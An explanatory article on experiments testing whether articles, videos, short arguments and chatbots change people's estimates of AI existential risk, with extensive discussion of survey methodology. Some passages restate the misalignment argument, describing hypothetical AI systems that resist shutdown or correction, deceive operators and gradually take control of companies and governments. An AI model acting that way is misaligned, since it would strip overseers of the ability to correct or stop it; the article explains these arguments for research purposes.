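# Does reading arguments about AI risk change people's risk estimates?

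## What are these experiments trying to find out?

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Its informal name is p(doom), internet-forum shorthand that spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of the danger.

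People who work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, tend to give risk estimates several times as high as those of most AI researchers. Superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, tend to give lower estimates than AI researchers do, according to a comparison of surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025).

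People in AI safety may give higher risk estimates than other people because they have read the arguments for the danger and most others have not. If so, reading the same arguments should raise other people's estimates. Researchers can test this by asking people for an estimate before and after an article, a video or a talk.

### What a risk estimate measures

Nobody can calculate this probability from past cases, so a risk estimate is a judgment. Katja Grace, who has led four surveys of AI researchers, advises readers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) to treat the answers as rough estimates. (AI Impacts is the research group behind the surveys.)

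Estimates of AI risk can be compared only if each states its outcome, deadline and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes three examples. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The gaps between these figures may partly reflect their different deadlines and conditions. Williams might give a far lower figure for a world with regulation, and Hubinger might give a higher one for the whole century.

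Survey questions vary in the same way. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version named future AI advances as the cause, another named human inability to control advanced AI, and a third added a limit of 100 years. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the version about AI advances in a survey at a Harvard book talk, but told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They acknowledge that this assumption may have raised the answers. A recent expert panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), considered an AI catastrophe that humanity could survive, one that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

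Grace and colleagues warn that seemingly minor differences in wording can change people's answers a great deal. Researchers studying persuasion can address this by asking the same question in the same words before and after people read the arguments. The estimates may still be too high or too low, but the change between them is easier to trust.

The measured change also depends on the kind of answer a study asks for. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges to choose from, and the analysis uses the middle of each range. A person who goes from 39% to 41% moves from the 20–40% range to the 40–60% range, so the analysis counts a rise from 30% to 50%, or 20 percentage points. A person who goes from 21% to 39% counts as unchanged. Other studies ask how concerned people are, or whether they think the risk deserves priority, and a person can come to find the subject more urgent without changing their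 probability estimate.

### Three explanations of the difference

Argument exposure means reading, watching or hearing a case for AI risk without discussing it in a group. For example, someone who reads a long article about lead in old water pipes may come to think their tap water is more dangerous without discussing it with anyone. If exposure explains the high risk estimates among people in AI safety, a person who reads the arguments on their own should raise their estimate and keep it raised. The increase, over one reading or many, also has to be large enough to cover a good part of the gap between the groups. Newcomers should raise their estimates more than people who already know the arguments.

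Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussing it together. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) gives the example of neighbours who meet after a school shooting. Most arrive tentatively in favour of stricter gun control and are likely to leave quite enthusiastic about it. On this account, reading about AI risk alone should change a person's view little, and the larger shift should come later, in conversation with people who already lean the same way. Discussion should also make a group of mildly sceptical readers more sceptical, whereas any effect of reading a case for AI risk should be to make both sceptics and worriers more concerned.

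These two explanations overlap, because Sunstein describes two mechanisms behind polarization and only one of them clearly needs a group. In social comparison, people adjust their position once they learn where everyone else stands, because they want others to think well of them. In the other mechanism, persuasive arguments, a group that leans one way produces mostly arguments for that side, and each member hears several that are new to them. A reading list can be just as one-sided, so a person who sits alone and reads ten essays by worried authors gets much of what this second mechanism would supply in a discussion. If a solitary reader's estimate rises, that shows a group is unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether a more balanced set of readings would have had the same effect.

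Selection is a difference between groups that comes from who joins, stays or answers, without anyone changing their mind. Members of a campaign against a new runway dislike aircraft noise more than their neighbours do, mainly because people who already disliked it joined. Sunstein notes that members who reject a group's direction may also leave, making those who remain more extreme on average. Surveys are particularly affected by who answers. When Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk for *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), 44 of about 117 replied, and Bensinger cautioned that people's views may have affected whether they did. AI Impacts tries to limit this by inviting researchers to a survey on "the future of AI progress", with no mention of risk.

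Worried people seek out material about AI risk, so people who have read about it would be more worried than people who have not, even if reading changed nobody's estimate. Comparing the two groups therefore gives only weak evidence that reading has any effect. If this selection explains the whole difference, a person who reads the arguments alone should finish with the estimate they started with.

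Selection and exposure can also work together. Suppose one reader in twenty raises their risk estimate from 5% to 45% after reading an article, and the other nineteen don't change theirs. The average rises by only 2 points. But if the readers who change their minds go on to work in AI safety and the others don't, the field will fill with people whose estimates rose sharply after reading something, even though an experiment on ordinary readers could find only a tiny average effect.

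None of this settles whether the high estimates are correct. A good argument and a merely persuasive one can both raise a number.

### The argument most studies present

Most of the material in these studies contains some version of the argument that capable AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend and may resist correction. AI Impacts' 2024 list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, breaks a similar argument into steps. According to this argument, humans will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but will not work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent, so they will gain the power to achieve their goals. AIs will then mostly control the future and steer it against human interests.

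A "goal" here is like a chess program's aim of checkmate, a comparison Holden Karnofsky makes in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). It implies no feelings or wishes. Unintended goals could arise because developers repeatedly adjust a modern AI system towards the behaviour they want, rather than writing that behaviour line by line, and do not fully understand the mechanisms that result. A system might therefore behave well during development but turn out to be pursuing a slightly different goal. The worry about correction arises because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to prevent its operators from switching it off or giving it a new goal, by deception if that works. Either change would stop it from achieving its present goal.

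People dispute several of these steps. AI Impacts lists the objections that AI systems may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans, and that greater competence may not outweigh every other form of power. The argument also seems to apply to corporations, which pursue their own goals more competently than any individual and have not ended humanity. What a study tests depends partly on whether participants see such objections. A study that uses a one-sided article measures how much the case for danger persuades people on its own, while one that uses a debate measures how much it still persuades them after an opponent has replied.

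### Three ways to measure a change

In a before-and-after study, the same people answer the same question before and after they see the material. The simplest version has no control group of participants who see unrelated material or none. It can show who changed their answer, in which direction and by how much, but not why. Therapy research has the same problem. *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* explains that clients may change between two tests because of outside events or their own natural development.

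Outside events matter more when there is a longer gap between the two answers. During a three-month course on AI, estimates may rise because of news about a striking new model or an alarming incident. Hardly anything else can happen during a ten-minute video. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a radiation safety training intervention for oncology nurses* used no control group for a similar reason: anything except the training seemed unlikely to change the nurses' knowledge or attitudes.

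A short gap between the two questions doesn't solve other problems, and may make some of them worse. The most obvious is the demand effect, a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researchers want to hear. After watching a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone, a person who sees the same question again can guess which answer would please. Kestin and Soares concede that their audience may have felt this pressure, and that anonymous answers only reduce it. The first question can also change later answers if it sets someone thinking about extinction for the first time. Memory may have the opposite effect, because some people will repeat their earlier number to look consistent, which would hide a real change.

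A subtler problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to the average when measured again. If a participant carelessly types 1%, their next answer will probably be higher whatever they read in between. Careless errors in both directions roughly cancel out across a whole sample, but not when a researcher picks out the people who started lowest and reports that they rose the most.

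A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems by randomly assigning people to different material. One group reads the argument and a control group reads, say, an article about gardening. Both groups are exposed to the same news and answer the same questions, so a difference between them beyond what chance would produce comes from the material. Suppose both groups start with a risk estimate of 9%, and the readers finish at 14% and the control group at 11%. The readers' estimate rose by 5 points, but the control group's rose by 2 without the argument, so the argument accounts for only about 3 points.

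Researchers can also test whether answering the first question affects people's later answers. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a digital education programme for Swedish municipal politicians* describes a design with four groups. Two groups see the material and two do not, and within each pair only one group answers the question beforehand. If people who skipped the first question give the same final answers as people who answered it, the question had no effect.

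Randomisation does not remove the demand effect, because people who read about extinction can still guess the purpose of the study better than people who read about gardening. It also does not guarantee that the result applies to other texts or readers. Some randomised experiments have no control group and instead give each group a different risk argument. These can show which argument is more persuasive, but not how much any of them changes people's risk estimates compared with no argument.

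Both designs usually measure the change within minutes. In a follow-up, researchers ask the same people the same question weeks or months later to measure retention, the share of the immediate change that remains. If an article raises the average estimate from 10% to 16%, and the average is 12% three months later, 2 of the 6 points remain and retention is one third. A control group is even more useful at the follow-up than on the first day. If its average has also drifted from 10% to 12% over those months, none of the article's own effect remains.

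Some participants also drop out before the follow-up, which *Treating Target Behaviors of Autistic Individuals With Applied Behavior Analysis* lists among the standard threats to a study's conclusions. Drop-out is a serious problem here because the people who reply to an email about AI risk three months later may be the ones the article worried most. Some readers will also have read more in the meantime, so their later answers reflect the article together with everything it led them to. That combined effect may be the one that matters for AI safety, where people rarely stop at one article, but it is different from the lasting effect of a single text.

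### Odds

Percentage points are awkward for comparing people whose initial estimates are far apart, so some of the later arithmetic uses odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk estimate of 20% means odds of 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 1 to 4. In probability theory, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If an argument doubles a reader's odds from 1 to 4, they become 2 to 4, and the estimate rises to 2 divided by 6, or 33%. For a reader who starts at 1%, with odds of 1 to 99, the same doubling raises the estimate to just under 2%. The argument had the same force for both readers, but it moved the first by 13 percentage points and the second by about 1.

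Measuring changes in odds also keeps repeated increases below 100%. Six rises of 15 percentage points would take a reader from 20% to 110%, which is impossible. If independent arguments each double the odds instead, the reader goes from 20% to 33%, then to 50%, then to 67%, and never reaches 100%.

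## How far do news articles, videos and explainers move the public's estimates?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation set up in Amsterdam in 2021, has twice asked members of the public for a risk estimate before and after showing them a news item about AI risk. It aims to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, writes about AI risk in Time magazine and campaigns for an international AI safety treaty. The Observatory therefore has a stake in finding that media coverage works, although some of its results are unflattering to its own work.

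### The first study

Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory ran the first study in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. She recruited 500 American and Dutch participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and ten groups of 50 each saw a different article or video. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading or watching their item. The average estimate rose 6.8 percentage points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to Otto Barten's *Paper Summary* (2023). A single reader who made the same change would multiply their estimated odds by about 1.6.

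Three of the ten items were videos: one showing Elon Musk's warnings, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's fear of AI. The other seven were articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox, the Washington Post and two Dutch newspapers. Videos raised estimates more than articles did, apparently by 4.8 points, which would make the average rise roughly 10 points for a video and 5 for an article.

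That doesn't show that video is more persuasive than articles. All three Dutch-language items were articles, so the difference could partly reflect country, and with only three videos, a single strong one could produce most of it. The CNN segment did especially well. In the comments on Barten's summary, Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation might be the reason. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the segment is an interview with the author James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. Kraus thought Barrat might simply be a very good speaker.

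### A list of possible causes of extinction

Georgiadis also asked participants, before and after the item, to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, from most to least probable. Participants counted as more aware if they added AI to their list or ranked it higher the second time. Between 26% and 64% did so, depending on the item, with an average of 40%.

This measures something different from a risk estimate, because a person could move AI from third place to first while thinking all three events almost impossible. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is also likely to have AI in mind when asked for a list.

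The Existential Risk Observatory nevertheless prefers the list. In the comments on its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2025), the author explains that many participants, when asked for a probability, "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk ("xrisk") from AI. This is a serious problem for the percentages, because if some of the people whose answers make up the 13.5% average were guessing, their second answer could easily differ from their first even if they hadn't changed their minds.

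Georgiadis's way of counting makes this worse, because any increase in a participant's percentage counted as an effect and any decrease counted as no effect. Suppose 50 people read an article that persuades nobody, and 15 happen to give a higher number the second time, 15 a lower one and 20 the same. By this rule, the article affected 30% of its readers, even if the average didn't change. Vasco Grilo made a similar objection in the comments, adding that the rule counts a tiny rise the same as a huge one. Barten answered that the full paper also analyses average changes. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is a change in the average, so it takes decreases into account.

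The rule is less of a problem for the list measure. Only about 7% of participants named AI before seeing anything, so no more than that could have moved it down or dropped it. Even if all of them did, the 40% who moved it up would still outnumber them by about 33 percentage points.

### The follow-up

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans, again in groups of 50, and this time also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Two of the seven items were opinion pieces in Time, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and the other by Barten himself and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

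| Item | Rise in mean estimate (percentage points) | Rise in median estimate | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 11 | Larger | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | Larger | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | Among the four smallest | 1.5 |
| The Economist | about 8 | Larger | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | Among the four smallest | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | Among the four smallest | 0.9 |
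| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | about 4 | Among the four smallest | 1.3 |

Estimates rose by an average of about 7.5 points across the seven groups, close to the 6.8 points in the first study. The Observatory's own article was one of the two that raised estimates least.

The CNN and Fox News videos raised the mean estimate by 9 and 8 points, but they raised the median (the middle answer when all the answers are put in order) less than most of the other items did. The Observatory suggests that a few very high answers pulled up these means. In a group of 50, if five people jump from 10% to 90% and the other 45 don't change their answers, the mean rises by 8 points while the median stays the same, or nearly so.

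A small rise in the median doesn't prove that this happened. The mean would also rise by 8 points, with no change in the median, if the 20 most worried people in the group each went up by 20 points and the other 30 didn't move. Telling these cases apart would require comparing each participant's two answers. In either case, the 8-point average rise doesn't describe the typical viewer's change well.

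The items also rank differently depending on the measure. The Fox News video raised the mean estimate about as much as the Economist article did, but it raised concern the least of all seven items. The article by Barten and Yampolskiy produced one of the smallest rises in the estimate but a fairly typical rise in concern. Some of this is probably chance. With 50 people in a group, a few extreme answers can move the mean by several points, so the order of the items in the table is unreliable.

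### Length and trust in the source

The Observatory combined the two studies and compared kinds of item by the share of participants who moved AI up their list. Longer articles tended to move more people, as one would expect if arguments persuade people, since a longer article has room for more of them. But the Washington Post article was about as long as the Salon one and moved far fewer people. Among the videos, the link with length was weak.

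More trusted sources also had larger effects. More than 80% of participants who saw items from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time had some trust in the source, compared with 55% for the Fox News article and 62% for the Fox News video. AI moved up the list for 52% of those who read The Economist and 48% of those who saw the CNBC, CNN or Yudkowsky items, compared with around 30% for each Fox News item. The Economist's four-point lead amounts to two people. The gap between Fox News and the others is harder to attribute to chance when the groups are combined.

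It still doesn't show that trust caused the difference. The items contained different arguments and different speakers, and the Observatory notes that several of the more successful ones featured famous people or professors. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first study, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative sample might have trusted Fox News more and responded to it differently. A better test would show everyone the same article and vary only the publication named at the top.

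Neither study had a control group, so some of the rise could come from demand effects or from random variation between a person's two answers. Neither study followed up with participants, though Barten says about half of such effects persisted in earlier research.

### Awareness since 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory has continued to ask Americans for their three most likely causes of extinction, without showing them anything first. The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. The latest figure comes from *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which suggests that faster AI progress and a summer of heavily covered incidents involving rogue AI systems may explain the latest rise.

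These surveys can't show how reading affects people's estimates, because each records a general trend and AI changed a great deal between them. They also miss people who know the argument but consider three other dangers more likely. The author calls the method rough and says the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself.

The trend affects how to read the two earlier studies. About one in fourteen of the people Georgiadis tested thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about one in three people today. If the argument has most effect on people who haven't seen it before, the same articles should now produce smaller rises in risk estimates.

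### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

A simpler method is to show people the material and ask whether it affected them. Noah Wilson did this with 100 Americans in a pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*. Wilson believes that safe AI requires a "massive mainstream global movement" strong enough to make governments slow AI development, and has since begun running public workshops with the AI Safety Awareness Foundation.

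Wilson randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts. One reported that many experts are worried. Another explained that AI systems may take their goals too literally, and may seek resources or resist being switched off to achieve them. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell honest candidates from schemers. The fourth was a story in which AI systems gradually take control of companies and governments. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including the reading.

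Afterwards, 79% reported being more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI (27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more), 19% reported no change and 2% reported less concern. 81% also reported at least slightly more support for federal regulation of AI.

Three of the five answer options were for greater concern and only one was for less, so if everyone had answered at random, 60% would have reported greater concern. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, whom Wilson thanks for having "graciously tolerated me talking their ears off about AI risks for months". They weren't new to the subject, and they had a reason to be encouraging.

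The story produced the highest average score and the text about literal goals the lowest, but differences that large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time even if all four texts were equally persuasive. Wilson also reports a Cohen's f of 0.228, which in this analysis measures how much the four texts differed from one another. Wilson takes it to mean that the reading had a moderate impact on concern, but it would be zero if all four texts had raised concern equally, even by a large amount. Random assignment can't isolate the effect of reading either, because every group read a text.

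A more basic problem is that people are bad at reporting how much their views have changed. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) shows that when people are asked how their views have changed, they often report what they think now. Someone who was already worried about AI and still is may tick "more concerned" because it is the closest option to "I am concerned".

One of their experiments was about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When Graham and Coppock asked people directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while most Republicans reported no effect. Other participants, chosen at random, read about Cornish either with or without the accusation and then rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation made almost no difference among Democrats, presumably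 because few would have supported Cornish anyway, but it reduced support among Republicans by two points.

Self-reported change pointed in the opposite direction to the experimental result in 12 of 20 such comparisons, a count unchanged by the paper's later *Errata*. When people could state their current opinion first, the share who reported a change fell by about 13 points among Democrats but only 2 among independents. So the bias may be milder for AI risk, if people have weaker loyalties on that subject than on party politics. But it can still be large on a question about worry. In a SurveyMonkey test described in *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people reported being more concerned about COVID when asked directly, compared with 17% when asked for their present level of concern and then what it would otherwise have been.

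The Observatory's before-and-after method avoids this problem because participants never have to judge their own change. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2022) gives the same advice for opinion polls in general, saying that asking the same question repeatedly is a much better way to detect change than asking people whether they have changed. Comparing two estimates also shows how large the change was. Wilson's 79% can't be converted into percentage points, and it could include many people whose risk estimate went from 2% to 3%.

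User ratings of a chatbot built by the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin are weaker evidence still. Samin's organisations want to stop anyone from building superhuman AI until it can be done safely, and the chatbot argues with users about why AI might kill everyone. After a reply, it asks for a rating from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). Samin (2025) reports in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* that the first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46. On their website, *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, the organisations (AIGSI × AISGF) interpret this as users moving "nearly halfway" to a complete change of mind.

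But the AI Safety and Governance Fund, one of those organisations, says the question above the scale is "How helpful was this?" A user who found the reply clear but remained unconvinced could reasonably choose 5. The scale has no suitable answer for a user whom the chatbot made less worried. One person who chose 0 explained that they were already convinced. Some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, which Samin finds suspicious because they were presumably already convinced.

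Samin's main worry is that people who leave a rating may not be typical of the chatbot's users. The average does seem to depend on who uses it. It was higher among users who came through advertisements, and the overall average fell after Samin posted the link on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a familiar topic.

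## How much of a before-and-after change is caused by the argument?

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds on ten arguments for AI risk, and showed some of them a fake eleventh argument that had nothing to do with danger. The Existential Risk Observatory had not used a fake argument. Grace and Young had just written the list of ten for AI Impacts, and wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace describes the results as very confusing and warns that the polls were small and the analysis casual.

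Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered". Each then read one of the eleven arguments, which were only a few sentences long. They said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling they found it from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

### The main round

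About 500 people took part in the largest round. After reading, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Across the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The Observatory's news items had raised estimates by five or six times as much.

Some of that difference is unsurprising, since a few sentences would be expected to change estimates less than an article or a television segment. The questions also differed. Grace and Young told people to suppose that humanity develops very advanced AI, and they counted disempowerment as well as extinction. This may be why their participants' initial estimates were higher, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Starting from the median, a rise of 1.3 percentage points multiplies the odds by about 1.13.

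Even the direction of the change is uncertain. Of the 500 people, about 100 (20%) moved up and 75 (15%) moved down. If each of those 175 people had chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 or 7 times in 100. Researchers usually want fewer than 5 in 100 before they rule out chance. The calculation is approximate because the percentages are rounded and the 500 include the people who read the fake argument.

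It also leaves out how far people moved. If rises and falls were the same size on average, both would have to average about 26 points to produce a net change of 1.3 points. Rises averaging 14 points and falls averaging 10 would also produce it. In both cases, the small average change includes some large movements in opposite directions.

### The argument about music

The fake argument was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI "might threaten humanity". It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and third from the top at being compelling. Grace says this counts against the idea that the arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell the difference.

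The ratings are easier to explain. AI will quite plausibly contribute to music production, so a participant could find the music argument compelling without finding it alarming. All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, so none could stand out by much. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but then cut their risk estimate from 26% to 0%.

The estimates are harder to explain away, but each argument had few readers. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument. Nine of them would have raised their risk estimate after reading a typical argument, and seven would have lowered it. Chance would often change the difference between those two numbers by four people, so an argument with no effect could easily rank above two that have one.

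In principle the music group could serve as a control group, but its 45 people are too few. If individual changes typically varied by 15 points, the group's average change would have a margin of error of more than 4 points, and the rise to be explained is only 1.3 points. Experiments with a large untreated control group avoid this problem.

The music group was also an imperfect control, because its members had just answered a question about human extinction and then read that somebody thought AI might threaten humanity. That alone may have led some of them to raise their estimates.

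### The best and worst arguments

The three arguments that raised estimates the most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. In one, AI gives some people far more power, and they use it to bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. Another was that AI will help more people develop dangerous technologies faster. The third was that events could move too quickly for humans to make meaningful choices about them.

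The next most persuasive arguments were about AI systems as dangerous agents in their own right. They included the argument about competent AI systems with goals of their own, which most studies use, and a comparison of AI to a second species that outcompetes humans as humans outcompeted other animals. This ranking is weak evidence because so few people read each argument, but studies that use the argument about misaligned goals may not be using the most persuasive one.

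The arguments that Grace and Young had thought weakest did roughly the worst. These arguments were that developers don't understand the mechanisms inside AI systems, that anything with large impacts carries large risks, and that AI will intensify harmful competition.

The argument that experts take the risk seriously did worse than all of these, which surprised Grace because people cite it constantly in public. A commenter on AI Impacts' post pointed out that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Most participants had probably started with a higher estimate, so they would have learned that experts were less worried than they were. The version in AI Impacts' published list gives a range of 0.4% to 5%, which is even more reassuring to someone who starts at 11%.

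People who lower their estimates after reading the experts' 5% estimate could be sensibly deferring to those who know more. They could also be anchoring, which means shifting an answer towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. A researcher could separate the two by showing some people the 5% as an expert estimate and others the same number as, say, the share of homes with a piano. Whichever explanation is right, the result is little evidence about whether expert concern is persuasive in general, because an article quoting Geoffrey Irving's 50% might well have raised estimates.

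The commenter also doubted the starting estimates, saying the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If people overstate their first answer, they can correct it when they see a low expert figure.

### Adding the counterarguments

In the first round, Grace and Young printed objections under each argument. One objection to the comparison with a second species was that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them. An objection to the argument from large impacts was that small changes often have large effects too, so by the same reasoning perhaps nobody should leave the house.

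With the objections included, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries, so the evidence of a fall among these 40 people is clearer than the evidence of a rise among the 500 in the main round. When Grace and Young removed the objections in the second and fourth rounds, estimates went up overall.

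The people who saw objections took part in different rounds from those who didn't, so the comparison wasn't randomised and something else could have differed between rounds. The reversal is still large, and a good explanation is that the objections were the last thing people read and nobody answered them.

Another commenter suggested following each objection with a reply. The reply might reverse the direction of the change again, or it might only cancel the effect of seeing that an objection exists and leave the effect of the original argument. Nobody appears to have tried this with these texts. Testing it would be useful because people who read a lot about AI risk do see objections, often in essays by worried authors who then rebut them. Their estimates could rise or fall depending on whether they last read an objection or a reply.

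### Sliders, buttons and "fifty-fifty"

Grace and Young had some people type their estimates, some use a slider and some choose a button showing a range. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions. Grace thinks this is because it is hard to hit the same number again on a slider if you don't remember it. Some of the 35% whose answers changed in the main round may therefore have been trying to give the same answer again.

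People who answered with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which surprised Grace. Buttons should make changes look less common, since they hide any change within a range. The similar rates would make sense if most people who change their typed estimate change it by a lot.

The format also affected the first answers. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Young's explanation is that the buttons for under 1% and 1–5% made very low answers seem more acceptable.

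Older research on health risks suggests another possibility. When people type in the probability of something unlikely, such as dying of breast cancer, suspiciously many answer 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this cluster of 50s disappeared when people chose from a scale with the options written out. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute the cluster to people using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know.

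Some of the high estimates typed into text boxes may be answers of this kind, and buttons would remove them. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by looking at the individual answers. If Young is right, people who answer with buttons should give more answers below 5%, whereas if "fifty-fifty" is the cause, they should mainly give fewer answers near 50%.

Answers that mean "I don't know" could distort a before-and-after comparison in either direction. Suppose 80 of 100 people estimate a risk of 5% and the other 20 type 50 because they have no idea. The mean is 14%. If five of those 20 learn enough from an article to settle on 10%, the mean falls to 12%, although nobody has become less worried. If the article instead confuses five of the 5% group so much that they type 50, the mean rises by more than 2 points, a larger change than in the AI Impacts polls.

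Researchers can check whether people's answers are real estimates by asking one more question. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. A study of AI risk could ask the same follow-up question before and after the argument, and report results separately for people who said their first estimate was good.

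### Answering the same question twice

People who give an estimate, read an argument and then see the same question again may take the repetition as a cue to change their answer. McDonald and Hanmer (2023) measured this effect in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*. They randomly assigned Americans either to answer a policy question once, with or without reading an argument first, or to answer it both before and after reading one.

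One question was whether the government should negotiate with drug companies for lower prices, which almost everybody supported at first. Among people who answered once, support was 72% if they had read that negotiation could limit access to new drugs, 23 percentage points lower than if they had not. Among people who answered before and after, support fell by 51 points after they read the same argument. A researcher with only the before-and-after result would conclude that most Americans oppose negotiation once they hear the objection.

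| Argument | Change in support, people asked once (points) | Change in support, people asked before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug price negotiation could limit access to new drugs | −23 | −51 |
| Washington, D.C., has had corrupt officials (question: should it become a state?) | −2.2 | −9.2 |
| Residents of Washington, D.C., pay federal taxes (same question) | +5.6 | +9.5 |

Only the first of these gaps is too large to put down to chance with much confidence. All three point the same way, though.

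McDonald and Hanmer suggest that agreeable people without strong opinions may change their answer because the survey seems to offer them the chance. They suggest that others may reason that nobody would ask for the same information twice, and conclude that the second question is really about the argument they have just read. The effect on drug prices was larger among people with moderate political views than among strong liberals and conservatives. Most people probably have less settled opinions about human extinction from AI than about either policy, so before-and-after studies of AI risk may be especially prone to this problem.

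Other researchers have found instead that asking people twice makes little difference to the measured effect, or shrinks it. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared the designs in six studies and concluded that asking twice tends to give the same results as asking once, with much greater precision. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test, with six experiments and 13,163 people, and found that asking twice made effects about 20% smaller. The spacing between the two questions made little difference. Jordan and colleagues suspect that some people stick to their first answer to be consistent, but regard their evidence for this as only suggestive.

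The studies calculated their effects differently, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. In one of Jordan and colleagues' experiments, people gave their opinion on foreign aid twice, and about half of them learned in between that aid takes up around 1% of the federal budget. The effect was the difference between those who learned this and those who didn't. If being asked again encourages people to revise their answers, it would do so in both groups and cancel out. McDonald and Hanmer compared each person's second answer with their first and had no comparison group that answered twice without reading an argument, so they counted the whole change as persuasion.

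The Observatory and AI Impacts both calculated their rises from people who were asked twice. In McDonald and Hanmer's three comparisons, the effect among people asked once was between about a quarter and three fifths of the change among people asked twice. If the same ratio held for the Observatory's news items, the item would account for 2 to 4 of the roughly 7 points. This is only an illustration, because people's answers about whether they favour or oppose a policy may change quite differently from their probability estimates.

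Random changes in people's answers also make it harder to tell how much of a change the argument caused. In three of Jordan and colleagues' experiments, 30% of people changed their answers between the two questions, close to the 35% who did so in the main AI Impacts round. Half of the people whose answers had changed thought their view had stayed about the same. Some may have forgotten their earlier answer, and others may have had no firm view to remember.

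Some designs show each person two opposing versions in turn. The first version can affect how people react to the second, and the usual statistical test may miss this. Liu and Zhang (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* by lowering one group's second answers in real survey data by 0.20 scale points. The test failed to detect the effect they had added. They recommend that researchers explain why such an effect should be small and calculate how large it would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

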